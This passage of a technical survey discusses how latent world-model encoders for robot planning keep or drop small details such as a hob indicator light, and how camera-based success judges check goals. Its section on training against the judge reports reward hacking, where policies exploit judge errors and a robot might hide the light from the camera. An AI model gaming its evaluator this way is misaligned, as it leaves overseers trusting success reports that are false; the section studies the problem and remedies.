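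Take two states that differ only in the hob light, with the pot held over the ring and a policy that now lowers it and so ends the task. The rewards are +1 and −1, and nothing follows, so d = 2. One step earlier, both states earn 0, so any difference comes from the second term. The dark light will still be dark with probability 1 − p, and the lit one will have become dark with probability p. To turn one distribution into the other, a share 1 − 2p of the probability has to move a distance of 2, so

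d = 2γ(1 − 2p)

With γ = 0.9, this is 1.76 for a light that flips once in a hundred steps and 0 for a light set by a coin toss at each step. The coin-toss light therefore needs to affect the latent state only at the moment of lowering.

If the two states differ only in the colour of a tea towel, the rewards are equal and the next states also differ only in the towel. Then d = γd, so d must be 0. An encoder whose distances match this formula keeps the light and drops the towel, even though the towel covers far more pixels.

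The distance also depends on the policy. If the robot lowers the pot only half the time, the distance between the two states for a coin-toss light falls from 2 to 1. If it only wipes the worktop, the distance is 0. So the training recordings have to include the task for which the light matters.

Toso and colleagues leave out the reward term. They argue that rewards would tie the encoder to one task, whereas a JEPA should support planning for goals chosen later. When they tested a reward head on their navigation task, its error fell close to zero early in training, so the rewards could add little to the encoder's training after that. They acknowledge that the reward term separates states with the same dynamics but different rewards. The two hob states are such a pair, and the distance between them is 0 without that term.

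Without rewards, the formula on its own puts all states at distance 0, because the largest distance D between any two states must satisfy D ≤ γD, which is true only when D = 0. The researchers prevent this collapse with a variant of VICReg. It requires the latent states to vary in every direction except the one with the greatest variance, because that direction mostly records the background in the pretrained encoders they used.

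Their model starts with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, which gives 384 numbers for each of 196 image patches. A small trainable encoder reduces these to 32 numbers per patch, making the latent state 12 times smaller. They compared the model with DINO-WM, which plans directly on DINOv2's features, on a maze task (PointMaze) and a block-pushing task (PushT). After training, they changed the background in four ways and, in a fifth test, added moving coloured dots. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts.

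| Task | Model | Success on the usual background | Average relative drop over five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM trained on varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% |
| PointMaze | JEPA-Bisim | 78% | −3.1% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 48% | 47.6% |
| PushT | JEPA-Bisim | 36% | 7.8% |

The negative figure is an improvement of only about one success in 50. On PushT, where both models were trained on only 1,000 samples, JEPA-Bisim did worse than DINO-WM on the usual background but better on the changed ones, where it succeeded about 33% of the time on average, compared with about 25% for DINO-WM.

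All five changes are irrelevant to the task, so the experiment tests how well the encoder discards irrelevant detail. The moving dots don't affect the agent, and a hob light that other people control doesn't affect the pot's movement, so a reward-free bisimulation loss treats the two alike. Toso and colleagues prove that states at a small bisimulation distance have similar planning costs, which they present as a guarantee of robustness. But the two hob states are also close under this loss, so the planner can't distinguish a safe ring from a hot one. An engineer who needs the encoder to keep the light should therefore restore the reward term.

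### Learning from an expert's actions

An encoder can also learn what matters from demonstrations of good behaviour. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepresentNav, a navigation model that learns its own representation space this way. At each position in the image, a small trainable network mixes features from many layers of three frozen vision models, which specialise in objects, geometry and motion. A vision-language model takes the mixture and outputs eight waypoints, and training reduces the difference between these waypoints and an expert's path. The same errors adjust the mixing network, so it learns to pass on features that help reproduce the path.

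RepresentNav predicts its own latent states for four moments up to 1.6 seconds ahead, then outputs the waypoints. The researchers tested several variants on 4,000 simulated trips to a given point.

| Prediction before acting | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 18.05% |
| Four extra latent vectors with no target | 15.90% |
| Generic target: averaged features from a standard image encoder | 22.00% |
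| Future states in the model's own space | 13.45% |
| The same, without the anti-collapse regulariser | 16.40% |

Prediction in the model's own space removed about a quarter of the collisions. A model with four extra vectors but no prediction loss achieved nearly half of this gain, so part of it may come from extra computation. Predicting the generic features was worse than predicting nothing. Those features were also averaged over the image, which blurs positions, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of using generic features.

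The choice of features made a larger difference than prediction did. Joining the final outputs of the three vision models, without any prediction, led to collisions on 28.70% of trips, compared with 18.05% for the learned mixture. The mixing network put 67% of the motion model's share of the weight on an earlier layer and 30% on the last. This fits the finding on PushT that an earlier layer can hold information the final one lacks.

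One predicted latent state also showed which parts of the space ahead were occupied, more accurately than any of four pretrained encoders did from the real future image. No training loss targeted occupancy, but the model plausibly learned it because an expert's path goes around obstacles, so reproducing the path requires locating them. The careful cook's recordings could likewise lead a model to encode the hob light, even though they contain no mistakes for a reward head to learn from.

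The method needs about 4.7 million navigation samples with expert waypoints. Chen and colleagues tested it only on navigation, and RepresentNav outputs its path directly instead of searching for actions that reduce a goal distance.

### Giving the encoder the task

The encoders so far produce the same latent state for an image whatever the robot is about to do. A task-conditioned encoder also receives the instruction, so it can keep the light when the robot carries a pot and drop it when the robot wipes the worktop. A common method is FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), which *FRAM* (2026) writes as

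F = (1 + γ(e)) ⊙ φ(x) + β(e)

where φ(x) is the grid of visual features for image x, e is a vector that represents the instruction, and ⊙ multiplies matching components. Small networks compute the scale γ(e) and the shift β(e), which are unrelated to the discount and the penalty weight that share their symbols.

If the planner measures distances between such features, FiLM can correct a detail that has too little weight. Suppose that a light left on adds 0.01 to the squared goal distance, while a pot 1 cm off-centre adds 0.04. The planner would then leave the light on if that let it centre the pot. If the instruction multiplies the light's feature by 3, the light adds 0.09, and the planner would instead leave the pot off-centre to turn the light off. FiLM's shift doesn't change the distance because it moves the predicted state and the goal state equally.

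FiLM can't restore a detail that φ has already lost, because equal features stay equal after the same scaling and shift. Where the instruction enters the network therefore matters. *TLC-DiT* (2026) uses the instruction to rescale the output of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, so it can only emphasise what DINOv2 kept. *Affordance2Action* (2026) describes a model that feeds task text into the later blocks of the visual encoder to locate small, visually subtle parts of objects. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) uses the words of the instruction to select information from the image patches, and trains the result to match the hand movements in the scene. These models serve control policies or locate parts of objects, and none of the papers tests whether conditioning helps a planner that uses a goal distance.

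### Effects on the predictor

Such a planner depends on a predictor trained on one set of latent states. If the instruction to wipe the worktop scales the light's feature to 0, a predictor trained only on that task has never received any other value, so its output for this feature is meaningless when the instruction changes to the pot task. The engineer has to retrain the predictor or give it the instruction as an input. With ten tasks, the second option can mean encoding each recorded transition ten times. The goal image and any stored latent states also have to be recomputed for the new task, because distances are only meaningful between states encoded for the same task.

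A predictor that receives the instruction could learn to forecast success from the instruction alone if every recording with an instruction such as "put the pot on the ring" ends in success. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEPA Dots* that an instruction should change which action a robot chooses but not the predicted result of a given action, since a pot falls the same way whatever the robot has been told to do.

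JEPA Dots avoids this by computing two latent states from a shared visual network. The dynamics state doesn't receive the instruction, and the predictor uses only this state, the robot's own sensor readings and the actions. The task state receives the instruction through FiLM and helps a policy choose actions. Switching the instruction while keeping the images and actions fixed changed the policy's output but left the predictions unchanged, as the design requires.

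On 40 simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the policy succeeded 84.9% of the time, compared with 76.0% for a baseline that received a task number instead of a sentence. On the ten tasks in the benchmark's LIBERO-Goal suite, the policy succeeded 88.5% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the baseline. These figures measure the policy's performance, since the predictor is used only to aid training, not to plan.

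If an engineer did use the predictor for planning, the predicted future would lack any detail held only in the task state. This matters little for a light set by a coin toss, because no predictor could forecast it and the robot can see from each new image whether it is on. It would matter more for a light that the robot switches itself, because a plan has to account for the result.

*FF-JEPA* (2026) keeps task input out of LeWM's encoder and predictor and uses the task only to choose intermediate goals. Nothing therefore has to be recomputed when the task changes, but the encoder doesn't recover any lost detail.

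### Aligning latent states with text

Text can also shape an encoder during training, without being an input to it. In contrastive training, the encoder receives a batch of images with captions and has to match each image to its own caption. The loss for image i is

−ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the vectors for image i and caption j, and τ is a constant. Keeping a detail lowers this loss only if it helps to identify the caption. Suppose one caption in a thousand mentions the hob light. For that one image, knowing whether the light is on provides at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information about the caption, so the average gain is about 0.0007. It is smaller still unless the batch contains a similar kitchen with the light in the other state. Captions written for the purpose, which mention the light every time, would raise the gain a thousandfold.

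*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) combines text with a JEPA differently. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder processes the image or video. A second network takes the encoder's output and a question, and predicts a vector representing the answer's text. Chen and colleagues call this network a predictor, but it doesn't forecast the effects of actions. Because the visual encoder is frozen and never receives the question, the text can't change which visual details the encoder keeps.

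The model is therefore useful evidence about what V-JEPA 2 retains. It correctly answered 69.9% of counting questions in the TallyQA benchmark and 61.5% of questions in GQA, which tests reasoning about objects and their relations. The best of the compared models scored 76.8% and 66.6%. Much information about counts and relations can be read from latent states that V-JEPA 2 learned without text, although the errors could come from either network.

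Chen and colleagues also tested the text encoders alone. Each item has two descriptions with the same meaning and a third with a different meaning. An encoder succeeds if it places the first two closer to each other than either is to the third. If the three similarities were random, it would succeed 1 time in 3.

| Text encoder | Attribute replaced | Relation replaced | Objects swapped | Spatial wording |
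|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.7% | 42.5% | 13.5% | 31.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 66.9% | 52.1% | 30.6% | 32.1% |
| Perception Encoder | 73.6% | 48.9% | 26.5% | 31.4% |
| VL-JEPA, before training on questions | 72.2% | 52.2% | 42.0% | 35.9% |

All four models are close to chance on spatial wording, and three fall below chance when two objects swap places in the sentence, probably because the two sentences use nearly the same words. If the vectors for "the pot is left of the pan" and "the pan is left of the pot" are almost the same, matching images to them does little to train a visual encoder to record which object is on the left. The models do better when an attribute is replaced, such as "lit" for "dark". However, this test covers only sentences, and none of these studies measures whether a text-aligned encoder keeps a small indicator light in an image.

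Alignment on this scale takes a lot of compute. The first stage of VL-JEPA's training used 192 high-end GPUs for four weeks, while LeWM trains in a few hours on a single GPU, so an engineer would normally download an aligned encoder instead of training one.

*VLA-JEPA* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language for robot control. A vision-language model receives the current images and the instruction, and outputs vectors that stand for the coming actions. A world model uses these vectors to predict future latent states from a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. Average success on the LIBERO benchmark was 97.2%, or 96.1% without pretraining on human videos, but several other methods without this world model scored about the same. The prediction loss can't teach the system about any detail that V-JEPA 2 drops. The policy may still detect the hob light, because the vision-language model has its own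 image encoder. The robot could then respond correctly to the light even if its world model omits it, so good behaviour wouldn't show that the world model is sound.

### Goals in words

Language can still be useful when it doesn't change the encoder, because a goal image is a clumsy way to specify a task. Feng and colleagues note that many tasks are more natural to state in words, and that a goal image may contain information the robot wouldn't have in real use. A photograph of the finished kitchen also includes the position of the towel and the colour of the daylight, and the planner can't distinguish these details from the goal. The instruction "put the pot on a ring that is off" leaves them out, and it applies to any of the four rings, which would otherwise need several photographs.

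With a text-aligned encoder, the planner could score a predicted latent state by its similarity to that sentence. But it is hard to specify a position to the centimetre in words, and the results on spatial wording suggest that text vectors would be poor at distinguishing such small differences. It is therefore sensible to use the photograph for the pot's position and the text for the light. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes training a predictor on the frozen, language-aligned encoder of a robot policy, and says this should let people ask questions about the embeddings. For the kitchen robot, someone could ask whether the ring is off. The answer could only be as good as the encoder, and if the encoder omits the light, the system might still answer confidently based on what is usual in kitchens.

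### Goals that nobody foresaw

All these methods select details by what somebody has already asked for. An encoder trained on rewards for pots and hobs isn't trained to keep the dishwasher's light, so it fails when the owner first asks the robot to unload the dishwasher after the cycle ends. Pendharkar's reward-grounded encoder was selective in the same way. Lee (2026) acknowledges a related limit in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, where instructions to a small robot model select from a fixed list of skills and the design doesn't address any others.

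Huang favours training without rewards for this reason. Unlike MuZero, a reward-free JEPA could reuse its learned dynamics on new tasks without retraining the encoder, but only if the encoder kept the details those tasks need. The two approaches fail on different goals, because reward-free training loses details that are hard to predict and training on tasks loses details that no task has needed yet.

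One remedy is to train on many tasks. Suppose a kitchen has 200 features, and each task depends on four of them chosen at random. After 40 tasks, a given feature has a 55% chance of having mattered at least once, but the chance that all four features of a new task have mattered before is about 9%. After 200 tasks, that second chance rises to 93%. Real tasks overlap more than this, which helps with common features such as an object's position. Rare features, like a light that matters only when the dishwasher is in use, would take far longer to appear. Training on questions about images, as RepresentNav does alongside navigation, adds variety more cheaply than collecting new robot tasks.

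Another remedy is to add labels when the new goal arrives. A few hundred may be enough, but they have to be used to train an encoder, because a new head on the old latent states can't recover information those states lack. To leave the existing model unchanged, the engineer can keep the old encoder and train a small second one that adds a few numbers to the latent state for the dishwasher light. The existing predictor still handles the old part of the latent state, and only the added numbers need a new predictor.

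If the whole encoder changes, the engineer has to encode the original images again and retrain the predictor, which is possible only if somebody kept the images. For a model like V-JEPA 2-AC, storing images instead of latent states saves space. An uncompressed frame of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 197 kilobytes, while its latent state takes about 721 kilobytes at two bytes per number. At four frames a second, 62 hours of video come to about 893,000 frames, or 176 gigabytes of images compared with 644 gigabytes of latent states. Encoding them again would take about two and a half hours at an assumed 100 images per second. For LeWM, whose latent state has only 192 numbers, the images take far more space than the latent states, but an engineer who expects the robot's goals to change should still keep them, at a resolution high enough to show small lights.

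## Checking the goal against the camera image

The images that an engineer stores for retraining can also show right away whether the robot has met its goal. If the camera resolves the hob light, the images show whether the light is on, even when every latent state omits it. The robot can therefore plan with latent states and then check the goal against the camera image. This test is called a raw-observation check, and the program or model that runs it is called the judge. Checking once per attempt does not slow planning.

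Some systems use latent states for both jobs. In Lee's robot model, a task counts as complete when the distance between the current latent state and the goal image's latent state falls below a threshold τ. Under certain conditions, the physical state is then within τ/μ of the goal, where μ is the smallest change in the latent state per unit of physical change. If the encoder omits the light, μ is 0 for the light, so the bound permits any error in the light's state. Lee doesn't present the bound as a guarantee, and the experiments don't estimate μ.

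Suppose the kitchen robot gets the pot onto a ring in each of 100 episodes, and the light is off in half of them. A latent check that is blind to the light passes all 100, of which 50 are true successes. Now suppose a judge of the camera image accepts 95% of true successes and 10% of failures. On average it accepts 47.5 true successes and 5 failures, so 90.5% of the accepted episodes are true. In general,

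share of accepted episodes that are true = qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

where q is the share of all episodes that succeed, s is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f is the share of failures that it accepts. The answer depends heavily on q. If the light is off in only one episode in ten, just 51% of the episodes that the same judge accepts are true successes.

### Ways to build a judge

Of the ways to judge whether an image shows the goal, a small classifier trained for one task takes the least compute to run. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) passes camera images through a pretrained ResNet-10 and trains a two-layer network on the output. To label the images, a person steers the robot through the task and presses a button when it is complete. The images marked this way are successes, and the rest are failures. *HACTS*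 (2025) used 200 successes and about 1,000 failures to train a classifier to recognise a closed bin. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, because success looks different in each, and counts an image as a success when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85.

A classifier trained on labels collected this way may learn the wrong cue. If the pot is on the ring in every success and off it in every failure, the classifier can score perfectly by checking only where the pot is. For some tasks, the 2024 recipe adds examples that are easy to misjudge. For the hob, these would be pots placed perfectly on lit rings. The engineer can stage more pairs of photographs to supply these examples and keep the original pairs for testing.

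A vision-language model can check the goal without being trained for the particular task. *TOPReward* (2026) computes a success score from the probabilities that such a model assigns to its possible answers, including yes or no. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes an open judge that receives the instruction, ten frames of the attempt and the final frame from any other camera. It then compares the probabilities of "true" and "false".

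The engineer also has to choose the question. "Is the light beside the front left ring lit?" specifies the detail to check, while "Did the robot complete the task?" requires the model to infer that the light matters. The engineer needs to test the wording on the staged pairs, because *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that visual reward models can give contradictory scores to the same attempt when someone rephrases the instruction.

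Either kind of judge may do better with a cropped image. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, note that judging an outcome may depend on only a few dozen pixels, such as those that show whether a gripper has closed. They gave a vision-language model four frames and the instruction, and asked it for a rectangle around the region that would show the outcome. A judge then received the clip cropped to that rectangle.

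With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures) from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 verdicts but introduced 160 new errors. It helped most on one set of simulated robot scenes, with a gain of 10.7 points, and hurt on some others. In a related test, enlarging the crop to the original frame size worked less well than leaving it small.

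The crop should come from the camera's original picture, because shrinking the whole picture first can erase the light. A 256-pixel crop around the hob controls keeps a 4-pixel-wide light at its original size. If the camera is fixed, the engineer can mark the light's position once, and the judge can be a threshold on the brightness of the light's 16 pixels.

A judge that compares raw pixels can still lose a small detail if it sums over the whole image. *QT-Opt* (2018), a grasping system, photographed a bin after each grasp and again after dropping the object back in. It counted the grasp as a success if the two pictures differed by more than a threshold. Of 28 recorded failures, 3 were actually successes, and the paper notes that the test might miss small objects. The same problem arises with the hob light. In a 224 by 224 greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, switching on a light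 of 16 pixels changes the total brightness by at most 16, while a change in daylight that brightens every pixel by 0.001 raises the total by about 50.

Stored images also let the engineer judge old episodes again, for example after realising that the definition of success should have included the light. RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds per episode on one high-end GPU. Chen estimates that scoring a catalogue of 68,555 public robot episodes at that speed would take 4.9 hours, plus the time to download and decode the video.

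If the engineer knows the judge's error rates, old verdicts can also reveal the true success rate. When the judge accepts a share a of the episodes,

q = (a − f) / (s − f)

If a judge that accepts 95% of successful episodes (s = 0.95) and 10% of failed ones (f = 0.10) accepts 27% of last month's episodes, only about 20% succeeded. This estimate is reliable only if the error rates were measured in the same kitchen with the same cameras, so somebody has to label a sample of those images by hand.

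### Why the judge cannot choose the plan

Camera images exist only for the present and the past, but the planner chooses among imagined futures, for which it has only predicted latent states. The judge can stop a false report of success or trigger a retry, but it can't detect in advance that a candidate plan would end with the pot on a lit ring. Decoding the predicted states into images for the judge doesn't help if those states no longer encode whether the ring is lit.

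A rejection also doesn't show the planner what to change. After the judge rejects a pot on a lit ring, the goal distance is still zero, so the planner can't reduce it by moving the pot. The rejection has to trigger a rule outside the planner, such as lifting the pot and waiting, or calling a person. Even this is too late if the heat has already cracked a glass pot.

This limit matters less for the hob light than for many other details, because the robot's actions don't affect the light. The robot can check the light just before lowering the pot, and if the light rarely changes from one second to the next, it will probably be in the same state when the pot reaches the hob. In contrast, whether the pot ends up upright depends on the robot's action, and no image taken beforehand can show that.

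### Before, during and after an action

The timing of the check can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose the robot retries until the judge accepts, finds the light on in half its attempts, and uses the judge that accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures. If the robot checks after putting the pot down, it puts a pot on a lit ring about 95 times for every 100 jobs it reports as done. If it checks while still holding the pot in the air, and the light doesn't change during the descent, that happens only about 10 times. In both cases, 90.5% of the reported successes are true.

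If the check is repeated until the judge accepts, each attempt adds another chance of a false acceptance. If the light stays on and the judge has an independent 10% chance of error each time, it has a 65% chance of accepting at least once in ten checks. Requiring three acceptances in a row reduces this to less than 1%. But real errors are rarely independent. Glare that hides the light in one image will probably hide it in the next, so requiring repeated acceptances helps less than this calculation suggests. The same problem affects the classifier in *HACTS*, which ran at every step of training.

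A judge can also examine a plan before the robot acts. *Guardian* (2025) does this with a vision-language model, which correctly classified 92% of valid plans and 85% of invalid ones. It detected only 63% of the plans in which a step named the wrong object. This kind of check could catch a written plan that leaves out waiting for the light. It doesn't apply to V-JEPA 2-AC's planner, which produces arm movements without written steps.

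A judge can check during an action whether the attempt is going wrong. *Robometer* (2026) estimates progress from video. A sharp fall in the estimate suggests an irreversible error, such as a dropped object or a spill, and a long plateau suggests that the robot is stuck. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots and found that none reliably detected the moments when progress on a task reversed. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest, detected 36% of them when it compared pairs of frames, and two thirds of its alarms were false.

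General progress estimates are also a poor way to monitor the hob light. Liang and colleagues found that vision-language models responded to dropped objects much more often than to misplaced ones, because a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction. Lowering a pot onto a hot ring looks like progress too. The robot would do better to check the light directly in every frame and stop if it comes on.

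After acting, the robot still has to check anything the action might have disturbed. But the check applies only to the moment when the image was taken. Somebody may switch the ring on a minute later, so if the light has to stay off, the robot has to keep checking.

### How accurate current judges are

FailBench is the broadest test of whether a judge can tell success from failure in unfamiliar recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them recorded on real robots, and kept the sources' own labels. About three quarters of the failures happened without anybody staging or editing them. The researchers tested 13 judges, which had to classify each attempt as a success or a failure.

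The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing gives 50%. If it made errors equally often on successes and failures, and half the kitchen robot's episodes succeeded, 77% of the episodes it accepted would be true successes, compared with 90.5% for the judge in the example. No model exceeded 60% on a set of precise assembly tasks, in which success depends on small differences in contact.

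In the recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected by hand, judges mostly caught a robot that moved the wrong object, but mostly missed a gripper that closed on nothing or an object that slipped. The model whose reasoning they read tended to count an attempt as a success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, an apple fell before reaching a bowl and never appeared again, but the model described it as clearly visible inside the bowl. This tendency is dangerous when checking the hob, because if no glow is visible, the light could be off or the image could fail to show it.

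Training a model specifically to detect failures didn't solve the problem. All five specialised judges that could be compared with their original models had lower average scores, although two of the differences were negligible. Some published scores are also easy to misread. The specialised judge RoboFAC-7B had a reported accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the episodes in that test were failures, and on a balanced sample it labelled nearly everything a failure.

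FailBench didn't include the newest large models, but Chen's comparison did. It covers 268 episodes on a familiar type of arm, the SO-101, and 459 episodes from laboratory and robot settings absent from RoboJev's robot training.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model RoboJev started from, same images | 88.1% | 79.4% |
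| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The comparison favours RoboJev, because it and its starting model received ten frames plus any extra final views, while the other three received four frames. Even so, all five models lost between 9 and 18 points in unseen settings. RoboJev's extra training helped on the familiar arm but brought no measurable benefit elsewhere. An engineer therefore can't assume a published accuracy will hold in a new kitchen.

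The same caution applies to a high score from a single source. On 279 attempts from one collection, *TOPReward* reports a 94% chance that a random success scores above a random failure, using an 8-billion-parameter model. When Liang and colleagues tested the same method on their own videos with a model of that size, its final score picked out the most complete attempt less often than chance would. The strongest judges' final scores picked out the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of cases, so some judges are already useful for sorting whole episodes.

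Models also score individual cases both too high and too low. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. It gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. None of these studies measures accuracy on an indicator light, so the engineer has to measure s and f on the staged pairs.

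### Details that the judge misses too

A raw-observation check starts from the camera image, but most judges pass that image through their own encoder. If this encoder drops the light, the judge, like the planner, can't tell a lit ring from a dark one. The most obvious mistake is to train a success classifier on the planner's own latent states, since the classifier would then receive the same input for both. A different encoder offers some protection if it doesn't also drop the light.

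Freezing the encoder limits what further training can repair. *PAKT*'s classifier uses a frozen ResNet-10, and RoboJev's training adjusted the language model but not the vision encoder. RoboJev also reduces images to about 288 pixels on the shorter side, so a light 4 pixels across in a 1,280 by 720 image would shrink to 1.6 pixels. The engineer can run the same probe on the judge's encoder as on the planner's. Adding more judges may help little. In FailBench, judges often made different mistakes, but a majority vote of the best three scored 78%, against 76% for the best one alone.

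A check also fails when the camera doesn't show the detail. The pot's handle may cover the light, or the recording may end too soon. This is common. When Chen had one person label 200 clips from public robot collections, the outcome was unclear in 65. Liang and colleagues found that more than a third of their single-camera videos showed too little to judge the task fully. Hiding the decisive view lowered the score of nearly every judge they tested, and no judge could report that the evidence was missing. Even when the view showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the judges that compared pairs of frames reported progress.

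The judge therefore needs a third answer, "cannot tell". Suppose something hides the light in 20 of the kitchen's 100 episodes, and 10 of those 20 are successes. A judge that treats a hidden light as off accepts all 20. It also accepts 38 successes and 4 failures from the other 80 episodes, so only 77% of the episodes it accepts are successes. If it answers "cannot tell" for the hidden cases, the figure returns to 90.5%, and the robot has to look again or ask a person about those 20.

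Another camera often helps, if the judge receives its images separately. With additional views, one 3-billion-parameter judge scored 0.48 instead of 0.38 on a combined measure of detecting rises and falls in progress. A different judge, which received the views as tiles in a single picture, didn't improve. A judge may also fail to reconcile the views. In a FailBench example, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, while two other cameras showed them on the table, and the model still reported success. It is safer to choose the camera that shows the light best and base the verdict on that view alone. If no camera can show the light reliably, a power meter on the hob may be a better judge than any vision model.

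### Training against the judge

The judge can affect imagined futures indirectly if the engineer uses its verdicts as reward labels to retrain the encoder. A new cost function alone would not be enough, because it still couldn't detect the light. If half the rings are lit and the judge has the error rates in the example, its verdicts give the encoder about 72% of the incentive to record the light that perfect labels would. A judge that can't detect the light provides no such incentive.

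Checking the goal this way becomes risky when a robot trains for many episodes to obtain better verdicts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot policy trained only on a vision-language model's judgments of an assembly task. Training exploited cases where the model wrongly accepted failed attempts, so the judged success rose even though the robot never completed the task.

In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues studied a less obvious case, in which real success improves too. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer's score as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer in 10.9 points more of its attempts. When they used the simulator's true outcome as the reward instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.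 In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, training with Robometer's score raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%.

The explanation uses a standard result about training that rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original behaviour. Under the best policy for that combined objective, the new probability of an attempt is proportional to

old probability × exp(r/β)

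where r is the judge's score and β sets how strongly the training resists change. With gentle training, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, because most other failures made little progress.

For the kitchen robot, suppose that initially 40% of attempts miss the ring and score 0.1, 30% reach a dark ring and score 0.9, and 30% reach a lit ring and score 0.8. With β = 0.4, the formula predicts that successes (dark ring) will rise to 51%, but that the dangerous outcome (lit ring) will also rise, to 40%, even though the judge scores it lower. The calculation assumes that the robot can shift freely between the three outcomes, for example by waiting.

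Overall accuracy can hide this problem. In the drawer task, a randomly chosen success had an 85% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen failure, but only a 54% chance of scoring above a wrong-drawer failure. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend running the initial policy before training, labeling the outcomes, and comparing the average score of the worrying failure with that of the attempts it could replace. This test took 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was correct in all nine cases, seven of them predicted in advance.

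They also found a fix for simulated training. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images. The robot then gained nothing by opening the wrong drawer, and the increase in wrong-drawer failures disappeared. This wouldn't help with the hob light, because the robot earns the undeserved score by moving the pot, which the instruction does name.

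*SERL* (2024) describes a remedy called VICE, which may suit the hob better. VICE keeps a set of known successes, labels every state the robot visits as a failure, and retrains the classifier after each round. The light is off in all the known successes but on in some of the visited states, so a classifier that can detect the light learns to treat a lit one as a sign of failure. Some visited states are successes mislabeled as failures, but the known successes partly offset these errors.

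Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews evidence from language models trained against automatic graders. Training with a grader that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, but models didn't learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time. A kitchen judge that reports the light as off whenever the light isn't visible makes a consistent error, and training could teach the robot to cause it by placing the pot so that its handle hides the light from the camera. The judge's acceptance rate would then rise while its verdicts became worthless. The engineer therefore needs a separate measure of success, such as the power meter, that isn't used in training.

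## Comparing costs and choosing a combination

A power meter is inexpensive, and checking the camera image once per attempt barely slows the robot. Among the more demanding remedies, a decoder lengthens training, a larger latent state slows every prediction, and sampling several futures multiplies planning time. A remedy could recover information about the hob light and still be useless if the robot had to plan for ten minutes before each movement.

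### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | Unit | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | GPU-hours | Once, and again whenever the encoder changes |
| Labels | Hours of a person's time | Before training, and again for each new goal |
| Latent size | Numbers per image | In every prediction and every stored latent state |
| Planning time | Seconds per action | Every time the robot plans |
| Checking time | Seconds per check | Once per attempt, or more often |

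An engineer can often use less of one resource by using more of another. In Pendharkar's experiment, an encoder needed only about 400 labels to keep the detail, which a person could supply in about 33 minutes at five seconds each. Training compute varies far more, from a few hours on one GPU for LeWM to about 129,000 GPU-hours for the first stage of VL-JEPA.

Latent size matters mainly because it affects planning. LeWM represents an image with about 200 times fewer vectors than DINO-WM, which keeps one for each image patch, and Maes and colleagues attribute LeWM's speed to this difference. But a latent state can't be shrunk indefinitely. When the researchers varied the length of LeWM's single vector, success on PushT fell if the vector had fewer than about 184 numbers and barely improved if it had more.

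### A budget for planning time

Terver and colleagues describe a planner's search by its number of candidates N, rounds J and steps H. With S sampled futures per candidate, the time for one plan is

T = N × J × H × S × c + n × d

where c is the time per prediction, n is the number of images decoded and d is the time to decode each one. A GPU processes many candidates at once, so c and d are averages over a large batch. A single prediction made alone would take longer than c.

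LeWM's usual search makes 15,000 predictions per plan (300 candidates × 10 rounds × 5 steps). If decoding takes 5 milliseconds per image, the decoding time depends almost entirely on which predicted states the planner decodes.

| States decoded | One future per candidate | Eight futures per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen plan's end state | 5 ms | 40 ms |
| Every candidate's end state | 15 s | 120 s |
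| Every predicted state | 75 s | 600 s |

Eight futures also raise the number of predictions to 120,000. Scoring each candidate with several models multiplies the number of predictions in the same way. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026), one planning call took 24 seconds with a single model and 74 seconds with three, because the program ran the models one after another.

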